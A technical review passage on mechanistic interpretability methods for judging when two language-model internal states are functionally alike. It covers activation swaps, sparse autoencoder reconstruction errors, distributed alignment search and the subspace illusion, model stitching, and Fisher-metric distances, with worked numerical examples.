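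The distance experiment also included the "pen" sentences and a similar pair, "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing", whose text is identical up to the ambiguous word. Both pairs remained in the final sets for all three models. Including them lowers GPT-2's average by only about 1 per cent in each layer group, so they cannot explain the late drop.

The researchers required each pair of sentences to produce predictions with a KL divergence above 0.5. In these pairs, the divergence between the model's predictions at "pen" or "cast" is exactly zero, so the researchers must have checked predictions from a later position.

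### What the swaps of ambiguous words show

In the swapping experiment, Scott and colleagues exchanged the two states of an ambiguous word at each layer, in both directions. For homonyms, the table gives the average top-10 overlap with the source's original prediction in each direction.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 and 0.34 | 0.79 and 0.77 | 0.97 and 0.96 |
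| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 and 0.34 | 0.73 and 0.78 | 0.95 and 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23 and 0.24 | 0.66 and 0.69 | 0.95 and 0.95 |

The early swaps may have had little effect, because the selection rules allowed an overlap of up to 0.4 before any swap. By the late layers, the recipient's prediction had become almost the same as the source's.

The paper doesn't specify where in the sentence these predictions were read, but the late results fit only the ambiguous word itself. At any later word, a swap after the last layer could not have affected the predictions, so the overlap would have dropped towards its original level. The selection of pairs also supports this. "The viral infection" and "The viral video", which are identical up to and including the ambiguous word, were not used in the swapping experiment for any model.

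When the prediction is read at the swapped position, as in the copying task with the Pythia models, a swap in the last layer always gives the source's prediction. The selection rules had already removed pairs with similar predictions, so the last-layer states could not have been interchangeable, however close they were.

The earlier layers are more informative. If the last of Llama's 11 late layers gave an overlap of 1 and the whole group averaged 0.95, the other ten still averaged about 0.945. By that stage, the state at the ambiguous word contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, and later layers add little from words such as "steep". This finding concerns where the model stores the context, though, and the states involved were not especially close.

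The Llama results come closest to showing that distance poorly predicts the effect of a swap. The median distance was 0.48 in both the early and late layers, while the overlap rose from about 0.3 to 0.95. However, the two measurements used different sentences, and an early swap leaves many more layers that can restore the original meaning from context. A stronger test would compare close and distant pairs at the same layer.

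Scott and colleagues also report a score called swap effectiveness. For a swap that puts B's state into A, the formula in the paper is

swap effectiveness = KL(A after swap ‖ A) / KL(A after swap ‖ B)

where A and B stand for the original predictions. The accompanying text describes a different denominator, the divergence between the two original predictions. This changes the meaning of the score. With the formula as printed, the denominator approaches zero as the swapped prediction approaches B, so the score grows without limit.

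The next table compares the two versions in a made-up case with two tokens. A gives the first token a probability of 0.80, and B gives it 0.20.

| Probability after the swap | Score from the printed formula | Score from the description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no effect) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| 0.22 | about 640 | 0.93 |
| 0.21 | about 2,600 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 (same as B) | infinite | 1.00 |

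The paper's median scores for homonyms in GPT-2 were 0.11 to 0.14 in the early layers, 22 to 25 in the middle layers and 820 to 1,033 in the late layers. Scores in the hundreds match the printed formula rather than the described version, which would normally stay near 1 after a complete swap. In the made-up case, moving the probability from 0.30 to 0.22 produces a jump similar to the one from about 25 to 820, so that jump does not mean that late states have 33 times as much influence. The overlap scores better show how much the prediction changed.

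In the last experiment, Scott and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time and measured how much of the difference between the two senses disappeared in later layers. In Llama, the distance between the states fell by only about 4 to 14 per cent, while the KL divergence fell by 95 to 100 per cent. In GPT-2 and Qwen, both fell sharply when the researchers zeroed early layers and much less when they zeroed late ones. The researchers could not explain why Llama differed. The KL results may again depend on the length of the states, because zeroing a layer removes the length they have built up.

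### Reconstructions that are close but change the output

Sparse autoencoders provide a more direct test, because researchers can replace a state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which lies close to it. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) compared these reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original state, using GPT-2 Small and 2 million tokens of text.

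Distance alone did not determine how much a replacement changed the predictions. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors at the same distance, depending on the layer, and raised the model's loss by about 2 to 4 times as much. For autoencoders trained on the output of attention blocks, the ratio of KL divergences was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee tested two possible explanations. Sparse autoencoders tend to produce vectors that are too short, but rescaling the original state to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect on the predictions, so the direction of the error was responsible. Errors at many positions might also have added up, but when Gurnee replaced the state of only one token, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence at almost every layer.

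Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. Gurnee compared the reconstructions of individual tokens with 500 random vectors each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, while others did far more.

One reader suggested that the result might count in favor of sparse autoencoders. If later layers filter out small noise but respond to changes along meaningful directions, they would not filter out the errors of an autoencoder that had learned those directions. Gurnee replied that the results varied too much for this to be the whole explanation.

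### The dispute over the random baseline

Gurnee also raised the most important objection to the comparison. Suppose a model has 1,000 dimensions but uses only 500. A random vector spreads its length over all 1,000, so only half of its squared length falls in the dimensions that matter. A reconstruction error entirely within those 500 would cause about twice as much KL divergence, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change. In this simplified picture, GPT-2 would have to use about 170 of its 768 dimensions to produce a ratio of 4.5.

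Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, confirmed that ordinary random directions make a poor baseline. Moving a state in such a direction changed GPT-2's predictions much less than moving it towards artificial states with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

Their own baseline had a different problem, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later identified. Moving a state x part of the way towards a target t gives

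x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt

When α is 0.1, the move adds a tenth of the target but also removes a tenth of the original state. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions that subtract the original state had a larger average effect than directions that do not. In a note later added to the earlier report, Heimersheim wrote that this might explain much of its finding that directions towards real states are especially sensitive.

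Lee and Heimersheim proposed using the difference between two other states as the direction. The two states could be real, or artificial with a realistic mean and covariance, and the choice made little difference to the results. They then repeated Gurnee's comparison and found the same large gap between reconstructions and ordinary random vectors. Compared with the new baselines, the average effect of the reconstructions no longer looked unusually large. At layer 6, it was nearly the same as the effect of differences between artificial states. Other layers varied considerably, so the new baseline does not fully explain the reconstructions' effect.

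The sparse autoencoder errors in Gurnee's experiment therefore do not seem unusually harmful for their size. Ordinary random vectors do unusually little harm, because much of each vector falls in directions that have little effect. The experiment is still a clear example of equal distances with unequal effects, since the reconstructions and the random vectors were equally far from the original states.

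The choice of baseline also matters for ordinary swaps. Replacing one real state with another changes it by the difference between the two, and Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that such differences affect predictions more than random noise of the same length. A researcher who used random noise to decide how close two states must be for a safe swap would therefore tend to set the maximum distance too high.

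Reconstructions can behave much like real states when a model's states are pushed towards them, even though putting a reconstruction in place of the original changes the prediction. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed states towards reconstructions, the model's final state changed fastest after 41.5 steps on average, compared with 41.1 for real targets and 52.5 for random ones.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing the internal states of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original state could predict 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error. They tested separately how this predictable part and the rest of the error affected the model's predictions. Both raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither was the main source of the damage.

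A closer reconstruction of the original state also does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right components. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from known features. Three explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

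## Swapping part of a representation, or swapping through a learned map

GPT-2 Small usually continues "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The state at the last word has to support that answer, but it may also hold information about the topic, the grammar and the order of the names. Two states can match on one of these and differ on the others. A single distance combines all the differences, and a whole-state swap exchanges everything at once, so neither shows which information the states share.

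A researcher can instead swap only part of a state, but it is hard to know which part. Early methods swapped chosen neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that these methods assume each variable has neurons of its own and require a brute-force search for them. Their alternative, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which combinations of entries to swap.

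### How distributed alignment search works

DAS tests a proposed algorithm. For the "John and Mary" task, the algorithm might check whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, then answer with the name in the other position. DAS would then look for the variable in this algorithm, which is the position of the repeated name.

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and decide how many coordinates, k, the variable gets.
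2. Multiply each state h at that site by an invertible matrix Q, usually a rotation, to get new coordinates z = Qh.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the recipient's z with the source's, and convert the result back with Q⁻¹.
4. Put the new state into the recipient's run and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the recipient if its variable had the source's value. Adjust Q to make the model more likely to give that answer, without changing the model's own weights.
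6. After training, make swaps on new pairs of inputs and report the IIA, the share in which the model gives the predicted answer.

As Grant and colleagues write it, with small changes of notation, the swap in step 3 is

new h = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh(r) + DQh(s)]

where r is the recipient, s is the source and I is the identity matrix. D is a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each of the k chosen coordinates and 0 everywhere else. The training loss is the average of −ln p(c), where p(c) is the model's probability for the predicted answer c after the swap. If Q is the identity matrix, the procedure swaps individual neurons. If k covers every coordinate, it swaps the whole state, whatever Q is.

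Suppose a state has only four numbers, (a, b, c, d), and training has found these new coordinates:

z₁ = ½(a + b + c + d)

z₂ = ½(a + b − c − d)

z₃ = ½(a − b + c − d)

z₄ = ½(a − b − c + d)

The later layers answer with the first name if z₁ is positive and with the second if it is negative.

| State | Original numbers | New coordinates | Distance from recipient | Cosine with recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
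| Recipient | (6, 4, −2, 0) | (4, 6, 0, 2) | – | – |
| Source A | (0, −2, 6, 4) | (4, −6, 2, 0) | 12.3 | −0.36 |
| Source B | (2, −1, −5, −4) | (−4, 5, 1, 2) | 8.1 | 0.35 |

Source A differs from the recipient in all four original numbers, and the angle between the two vectors is about 111 degrees. But z₁ is 4 in both, so swapping it leaves the recipient at (6, 4, −2, 0) and the output can't change. Source B is closer to the recipient by both measures, yet swapping in its z₁ produces (2, 0, −6, −4) and reverses the answer. This second swap is also a positive control for the first because it confirms that z₁ affects the answer. The recipient and source A are therefore alike in name position, though they could still lead to different predictions in a task that depends on z₂.

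Swapping along one direction can be enough to change a real model's answer too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to find a single direction for name position in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after layer 8. When they swapped the value along this direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, the model chose the wrong name 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent when they swapped the whole state. They had trained the direction to have this effect, whereas a whole-state swap also brings in everything else that differs between the two runs.

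### The subspace illusion

A partial swap can give the predicted answer even if the model never uses the swapped direction to produce it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, with a dormant part, which hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it varied.

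Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the recipient's input is 1 and the source's is 5.

| Part swapped | Hidden values after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
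| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Along the last direction, the source has the value 5/√2 and the recipient 1/√2, so the swap adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ doesn't affect the output, but the change in h₂ adds 4 to it. The result looks like a perfect transfer of the input, although h₃ still has its old value and h₂ has a value that no input produces.

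Feed-forward blocks allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each block computes 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden values in layer 8, where earlier work on the "John and Mary" circuit had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward block. They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average after the swap.

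| Part swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole state in the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

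Swapping everything in the block slightly helped the right answer, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing that direction's null-space part, which could have no effect by itself, eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the corresponding check, because swapping it without its null-space part still changed 63.1 per cent of answers.

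Makelov and colleagues consider another interpretation, in which the block contains two real signals for name position that normally cancel, and the swap changes only one of them. They think this unlikely because their results suggest that such a direction exists in every feed-forward block between two components that communicate a feature.

The mechanism may also explain why fact editing can work in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Fact editing changes a model's factual output through a simple (rank-1) change to one weight matrix. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may work by activating a dormant direction.

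### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs make hidden values vary in many directions, and that there is no reason for a faithful direction to avoid the ones that the next matrix ignores.

They support this with the copying network, splitting the direction of h₃, the value that carries the signal, into a relevant part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the relevant part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under Makelov and colleagues' test.

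However, this result depends on leaving the relevant part at its reduced length of 0.45. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it removes the illusion.

Even with the correction, the misleading direction also passes the test in this network. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the relevant part of any direction points along (0, 2, 1), and a full swap along it always gives 5. In GPT-2, hundreds of dimensions of the hidden vector affect the block's output, so the relevant parts of two directions can differ, which makes the test more informative.

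Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the copying network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer would give the misleading direction the role of h₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block's values with those of the residual stream.

The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 figures differently. Wu and colleagues obtained almost the same IIA for the feed-forward block, about 4 per cent, and consider it a failure to find anything. GPT-2 gets more than 90 per cent of the prompts right, and their direction in the residual stream reached 70 per cent. They add that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial. For instance, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

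That example is far from the measured case. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7 per cent of it lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that several components often contribute to one signal, and three effects of this size would together reverse the answer. The swap therefore had a substantial effect, but a researcher who required a high IIA would not have accepted this direction as the place where GPT-2 represents name position.

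Wu and colleagues' objection to a further experiment is stronger. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction fitted to one pair may do no more than force the source's answer, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. (Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.)

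A researcher who uses a partial swap to judge similarity can check whether the result is misleading by also swapping the whole component. If swapping the part has a large effect and swapping the whole has almost none, either the partial swap has activated something normally inactive or two real effects normally cancel. In both cases, the partial swap misrepresents what the component contributes in an ordinary run.

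### Stitching two networks together

Swapping states between two networks is harder because their coordinates have no shared meaning. The fifth number in one network's state doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other's, and the states may differ in length. A researcher therefore needs a learned map from one network's states to the other's before swapping anything.

Model stitching is the simplest method. It joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a trainable map T:

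output = B_late(T(A_early(x)))

Training changes only T. If the stitched network performs about as well as B alone, A's states contain the information B's late layers need, in a form T can convert.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested whether this score identifies corresponding layers. They trained 16 small image classifiers, each with an accuracy above 90 per cent, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks. A layer could replace almost any layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. For example, states from three-quarters of the way through one network worked well when passed to a layer a quarter of the way through another.

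Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers still contain the image's class, which may be all a stitch needs to pass on. Alternatively, the stitch may "hack" the receiving network with states unlike any it normally produces. They compared the stitched states with the states the receiving layer normally gets. The stitched states were usually further from these normal states than the outputs of a map trained to imitate them, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

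Almudévar and Ortega argue that stitching in one direction is not enough to show functional similarity. A layer's input can always replace its output if the stitch does the layer's own computation, but the reverse may fail if the layer has discarded information. They therefore score both directions and use the lower score. Hernandez and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry: late states worked in early layers more often than early states worked in late layers. The two results are compatible, since a simple stitch may be unable to reproduce the computation of several skipped layers, while a late state keeps most of the information needed to identify the class.

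### Swapping both ways between networks

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines stitching with DAS. Each network gets its own rotation (with a scaling factor), and the swap transfers only a chosen block of the rotated coordinates:

new h_B = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + DQ_A h_A]

The rest of B's state stays in place. For two networks, training covers swaps from A to B, from B to A, and within each network. The within-network swaps encourage the maps to separate the information that affects behaviour from the rest. The score is the lowest IIA in any direction on new data. Comparing five networks takes five maps, whereas ordinary stitching would need 20.

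Most of Grant's experiments use small networks that learn to count. Each network receives between 1 and 20 tokens, then a signal, and must produce as many response tokens as it received before the signal. Some of the networks are GRUs, a recurrent design that carries all its information about earlier tokens in a single state.

Between two GRUs trained from different random starts, Model Alignment Search could transfer the behaviour with as few as four coordinates. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 matrix, so everything it transferred fitted into two dimensions. The lower number doesn't make stitching the better test, because a stitch replaces B's whole state and so needs only one adequate vector for each behaviour. It can also draw on information in A that A doesn't use. A partial swap has to work alongside whatever remains of B's state.

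Grant also compared the method with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which involves no swaps. RSA takes a set of inputs, measures how different each pair of states is within network A, does the same within network B, and correlates the two lists of differences. It needs no map between the networks because it never compares a state from A directly with one from B.

The two methods gave conflicting results in both directions. RSA gave the embeddings of two GRUs trained on the same task a lower score than their later states, although behaviour transferred well between the embeddings. Part of this gap comes from Grant's use of a rank correlation in RSA. With an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the scores returned to near their maximum.

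The other, more informative disagreement arose when Grant compared a GRU's later states with those of a two-layer transformer. RSA suggested more similarity than the swaps did. Earlier work had found that the transformer recalculates the count from previous tokens at every step, so changing its state at one position doesn't reset the count, whereas it would in a GRU. The low IIA reflects a real difference in where the networks get the count from, but it does not show that their states encode different numbers.

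*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparisons between models and brains. It argues that scores such as RSA can show that two groups of neurons collectively do the same job, but not whether the groups are organised in the same way.

Model Alignment Search can also compare one kind of information at a time. Grant trained GRUs on variants of the counting task, including one that required the count's remainder after division by 4 and another that required rounding the count to a multiple of 3. DAS found a number variable in each network, but the variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks, so the networks seem to encode numbers differently depending on the task.

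In a test on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, models fine-tuned to produce toxic text matched one another better than they matched non-toxic models. The non-toxic models did not match one another better than they matched the toxic ones, so a low score alone would not identify a toxic model. Grant acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee that irrelevant activity is removed, so it can be affected by the subspace illusion.

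### Maps flexible enough to match anything

A learned map can succeed because the states are alike or because the map does the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how serious this problem becomes without limits on the map. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some invertible map gives a perfect IIA. The conditions are:

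- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network's parts can be matched to the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

If every input has its own state, the state identifies the input, and an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can match every combination of coordinates that a swap might create to a state that leads to the required answer. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that training on limited data will find it.

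In practice, training often found a map that gave high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On the "John and Mary" task, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map and reached an IIA of 100 per cent on Pythia language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the solution. When the map was a rotation, IIA followed the model's progress in training much more closely.

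Another experiment had a known right answer. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to calculate

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

by first working out the two brackets. The same result follows from a different algorithm, which works out Q and "P or R" separately and then combines them. With a rotation, the IIA in the second layer was perfect for the algorithm they had trained and only about 0.75 for the alternative. With the non-linear map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly, so the IIA could no longer identify the one that the network used.

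Restricting the map to rotations therefore restores some meaning to a successful swap, but the restriction needs a justification. It suits a network that stores each variable along straight directions, but would miss a variable stored along a curve. Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. IIA with their rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so a rotation can contribute part of the solution itself. Restricting the map to rotations also doesn't prevent the subspace illusion, which Makelov and colleagues produced with a linear method.

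A more direct check is to test the map on content it wasn't trained on. In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues kept the test sentences separate from the training sentences, but the same names could appear in both. When they used different names for testing, even the non-linear map failed on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with random weights. On the trained version of the same model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and a rotation scored reasonably well. The appendix shows that only the random model failed, although the paper's main text describes a general failure of the map to carry over to new names. The check separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not, though only for one task and one model size.

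Random networks are a useful control. Hernandez and colleagues stitched them in the same way as their trained classifiers and mostly got low accuracy, so the stitches were not powerful enough to solve the task alone. The exceptions were near the start or end of the networks, where the stitch had few random layers to compensate for. Another way to limit the map is to add a training loss that penalises swapped states for straying from natural ones, as Grant and colleagues did.

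Similarity still depends on the map under each of these limits. Almudévar and Ortega show that two representations can differ under one family of maps but be equivalent under a more flexible one, so anyone claiming similarity has to name the family. A whole-state swap within a single model avoids this problem because it copies the vector unchanged, without a learned map.

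## Distances weighted by effect on the output

To test whether two states are interchangeable, a researcher has to run the model again for every pair. Cosine and Euclidean distance need no extra runs, but they don't account for how later layers use the states. Some newer distances are also formulas, but they weight each direction by how much a small step along it changes the model's output.

### Weighting a step by the gradient

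An early example is the gradient-weighted distance that Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tested on GPT-2. It uses the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which is a vector of the rates at which the loss changes with each entry of the state. For a step δ from one state to another, the distance is

|∇L · δ|

If the gradient is (3, 0), a step of (0, 10) has a distance of 0, while a step of (0.1, 0) has a distance of 0.3.

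Olmo and colleagues pushed GPT-2's internal vectors in random directions by varying amounts. The length of a push correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and a push's effect could vary up to a thousandfold depending on its direction. The gradient-weighted distance correlated more strongly with the change in loss, especially in later layers and for small pushes.

They also found that, from layer 3 onwards, the loss changed faster along the difference between two real states than along random directions, even those with a realistic covariance. Lee and Heimersheim had found little difference between real and artificial states of this kind, but they measured the effect of longer steps on the whole prediction.

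The gradient-weighted distance depends only on the loss, so it can be 0 even when the prediction changes. Suppose the next token in the text is "of", and a step moves probability from "was" to "account" without affecting the probability of "of". The loss at that token stays the same, so the distance is 0.

### Deriving the pullback Fisher metric

The pullback Fisher metric takes all tokens into account. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives it for states in the middle of a transformer by following the effect of a small change δ to one state through the rest of the model. The states at the other positions stay fixed until the later layers recompute them.

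1. The later layers turn the state h into a final state. The Jacobian J is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes with entry j of h. A small step δ therefore moves the final state by about Jδ.

2. The unembedding matrix has a row w(y) for each token y, and a step Δ in the final state changes that token's logit by w(y) · Δ. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between these changes matter. The softmax Fisher matrix H measures their spread:

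   H = Σ p(y) (w(y) − w̄)(w(y) − w̄)ᵀ

Here p(y) is the probability of token y, w̄ is the average of the rows, weighted by these probabilities, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The quantity ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by p(y). For a small step, the KL divergence is about half this variance.

3. Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

   KL(before ‖ after) ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀHJδ = ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

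The matrix G is called the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a measure of change in the output back to an earlier layer. A step δ has length √(δᵀGδ) under this metric.

KL divergence is never negative and is zero when there is no step, so it is at its minimum there and its slope is zero. The approximation therefore has no term proportional to δ. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) shows that the curvature of the later layers is absent from the approximation for the same reason. The remaining error is at most proportional to the cube of the step's length. Halving a small step therefore cuts the estimated KL divergence to a quarter and the bound on the error to an eighth.

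Gradient-weighted distance is closely related to this metric. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, write the metric in terms of g(y), the gradient of ln p(y) with respect to the state, which gives

δᵀGδ = Σ p(y) (g(y) · δ)²

If the loss covers only the next token, the gradient-weighted distance is |g(y) · δ|, where y is the token that actually comes next. The Fisher metric averages (g(y) · δ)² over every token y the model might have predicted.

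No layers remain after the final state, so J has no effect there and G equals H. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) notes that the number of directions with nonzero weight is then at most the smaller of the state's dimension and one less than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the KL divergence between two final states, so the approximation is useful mainly in earlier layers.

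### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "of" and "account", and a state has two coordinates, (h₁, h₂). The logit for "of" is 2h₁ and the logit for "account" is always 0. If p is the probability of "of", the formula above becomes

δᵀGδ = 4p(1 − p)δ₁²

where δ₁ is the change in h₁. The second coordinate has no weight because it never affects the output.

| Start | End | Euclidean distance | Predicted KL | Actual KL |
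|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| (3, 0) | (3.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
| (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 6 | 0.18 | 5.97 |

The first step is ten times as long as the second in unweighted distance, but its weighted length is zero. The second and third steps have the same unweighted length and direction, and each multiplies the odds in favour of "of" by about 2.7. But at (3, 0) the model already gives "of" a probability of 0.998, so the same change in the odds barely affects the distribution. Like KL divergence, the metric is therefore insensitive to changes in near-certain predictions.

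In the last row, the prediction changes from almost certainly "of" to almost certainly "account", yet the metric at the starting point gives an estimated KL divergence of only 0.18. It measures the sensitivity at (3, 0), where the output is nearly flat, so it doesn't reflect the steep region around h₁ = 0.

### How few directions carry the metric

If later layers were equally sensitive in all directions, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the metric would rank steps from a given state exactly as Euclidean distance does. Wang and colleagues computed G at 100 text positions for each of four layers of GPT-2 Small and compared each G with the closest multiple of the identity. They also calculated the effective rank of each G, which is 20 if 20 directions carry equal weight and the rest carry none, and lower if a few of those 20 dominate.

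| Layer | Median effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions | Relative difference from Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 98.0% |

The differences in the last column are less dramatic than they look, because a metric that weighted 77 of the 768 directions equally and ignored the rest would already differ from the closest Euclidean one by 95 per cent on this scale. The effective rank is easier to interpret, and it fits Gurnee's suggestion that much of a random vector falls in directions with little effect.

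For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median effective rank was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues could not compute the full metric for models of this size, so they kept only the strongest 50 or so directions. This capped the effective rank at about 50, whereas the full calculation for GPT-2 gave more than 100 in two layers. The larger models' metrics are clearly concentrated in a few directions, but the figures may exaggerate the contrast with GPT-2.

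They also tested whether the weighting helps with deliberate changes to a state. The aim was to make the model prefer a different verb form, such as "runs" instead of "run", while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. They compared steps chosen with the metric to steps chosen with G replaced by the identity matrix, where both produced the same change in verb form. The unweighted steps typically caused 1.30 times as much KL divergence among the other tokens in GPT-2, 1.79 times as much in Llama and 2.45 times as much in Qwen.

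In GPT-2, a metric at least 97 per cent different from Euclidean distance reduced the side effects by only about a quarter. The Qwen figure covers a minority of cases, because the unweighted steps reached only 23 to 36 per cent of the targets in the layers compared. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

### Tests across models

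Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the approximation in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters by changing states a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model. Across 99 measurements, the actual KL divergence was 0.948 to 1.224 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000. The changes were deliberately small, so the close match confirms the derivation but does not show how well the metric predicts the effect of a swap between distant states.

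A second experiment used changes that researchers might want to make in practice. Picozzi set one active feature of a sparse autoencoder to zero at a time in Pythia-410M, repeating this 303 times. The predicted KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured one. The strength of the feature's activation, a simpler measure that ignores later layers, reached 0.896. Removing a strongly active feature tends to make a larger difference, so an unweighted measure can work well if the changes vary enough in size.

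Tanvir and Zhong removed this advantage by comparing changes of nearly equal size. They rewrote prompts in two ways, one that kept the meaning and one that changed it. They then paired rewrites whose states had moved Euclidean distances within 10 per cent of each other, and counted how often the rewrite that changed the meaning produced at least twice as much KL divergence as the one that kept it.

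| Model | Share of matched pairs |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 24.1% |
| Gemma | 17.1% |
| Qwen | 12.6% |
| LLaMA | 5.8% |

These shares exclude pairs in which the meaning-preserving rewrite had the larger effect, so they understate how often equal distances have unequal effects. Still, a large majority of pairs showed no such gap, so Euclidean distance had some use here.

Tanvir and Zhong also used the metric to find 16 directions to which predictions were more sensitive around prompts with changed meanings than around paraphrases. At layer 10 of seven language models, they then swapped either the part of the state along these directions or the rest of the state. When the source had a different meaning, swapping the 16 directions caused an average KL divergence of 3.79 nats, while swapping the rest caused 2.04. When the source was a paraphrase, swapping the 16 directions caused only 0.003. A small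 part of the state therefore had the larger effect, but the other directions still mattered, since 2.04 nats is a large change.

Distances under the metric also do not depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its states. Braun and colleagues' elephant-shaped hidden vectors illustrated that a network can change these coordinates without changing its outputs. Such a change generally alters Euclidean distances, but δᵀGδ stays the same because G changes to compensate.

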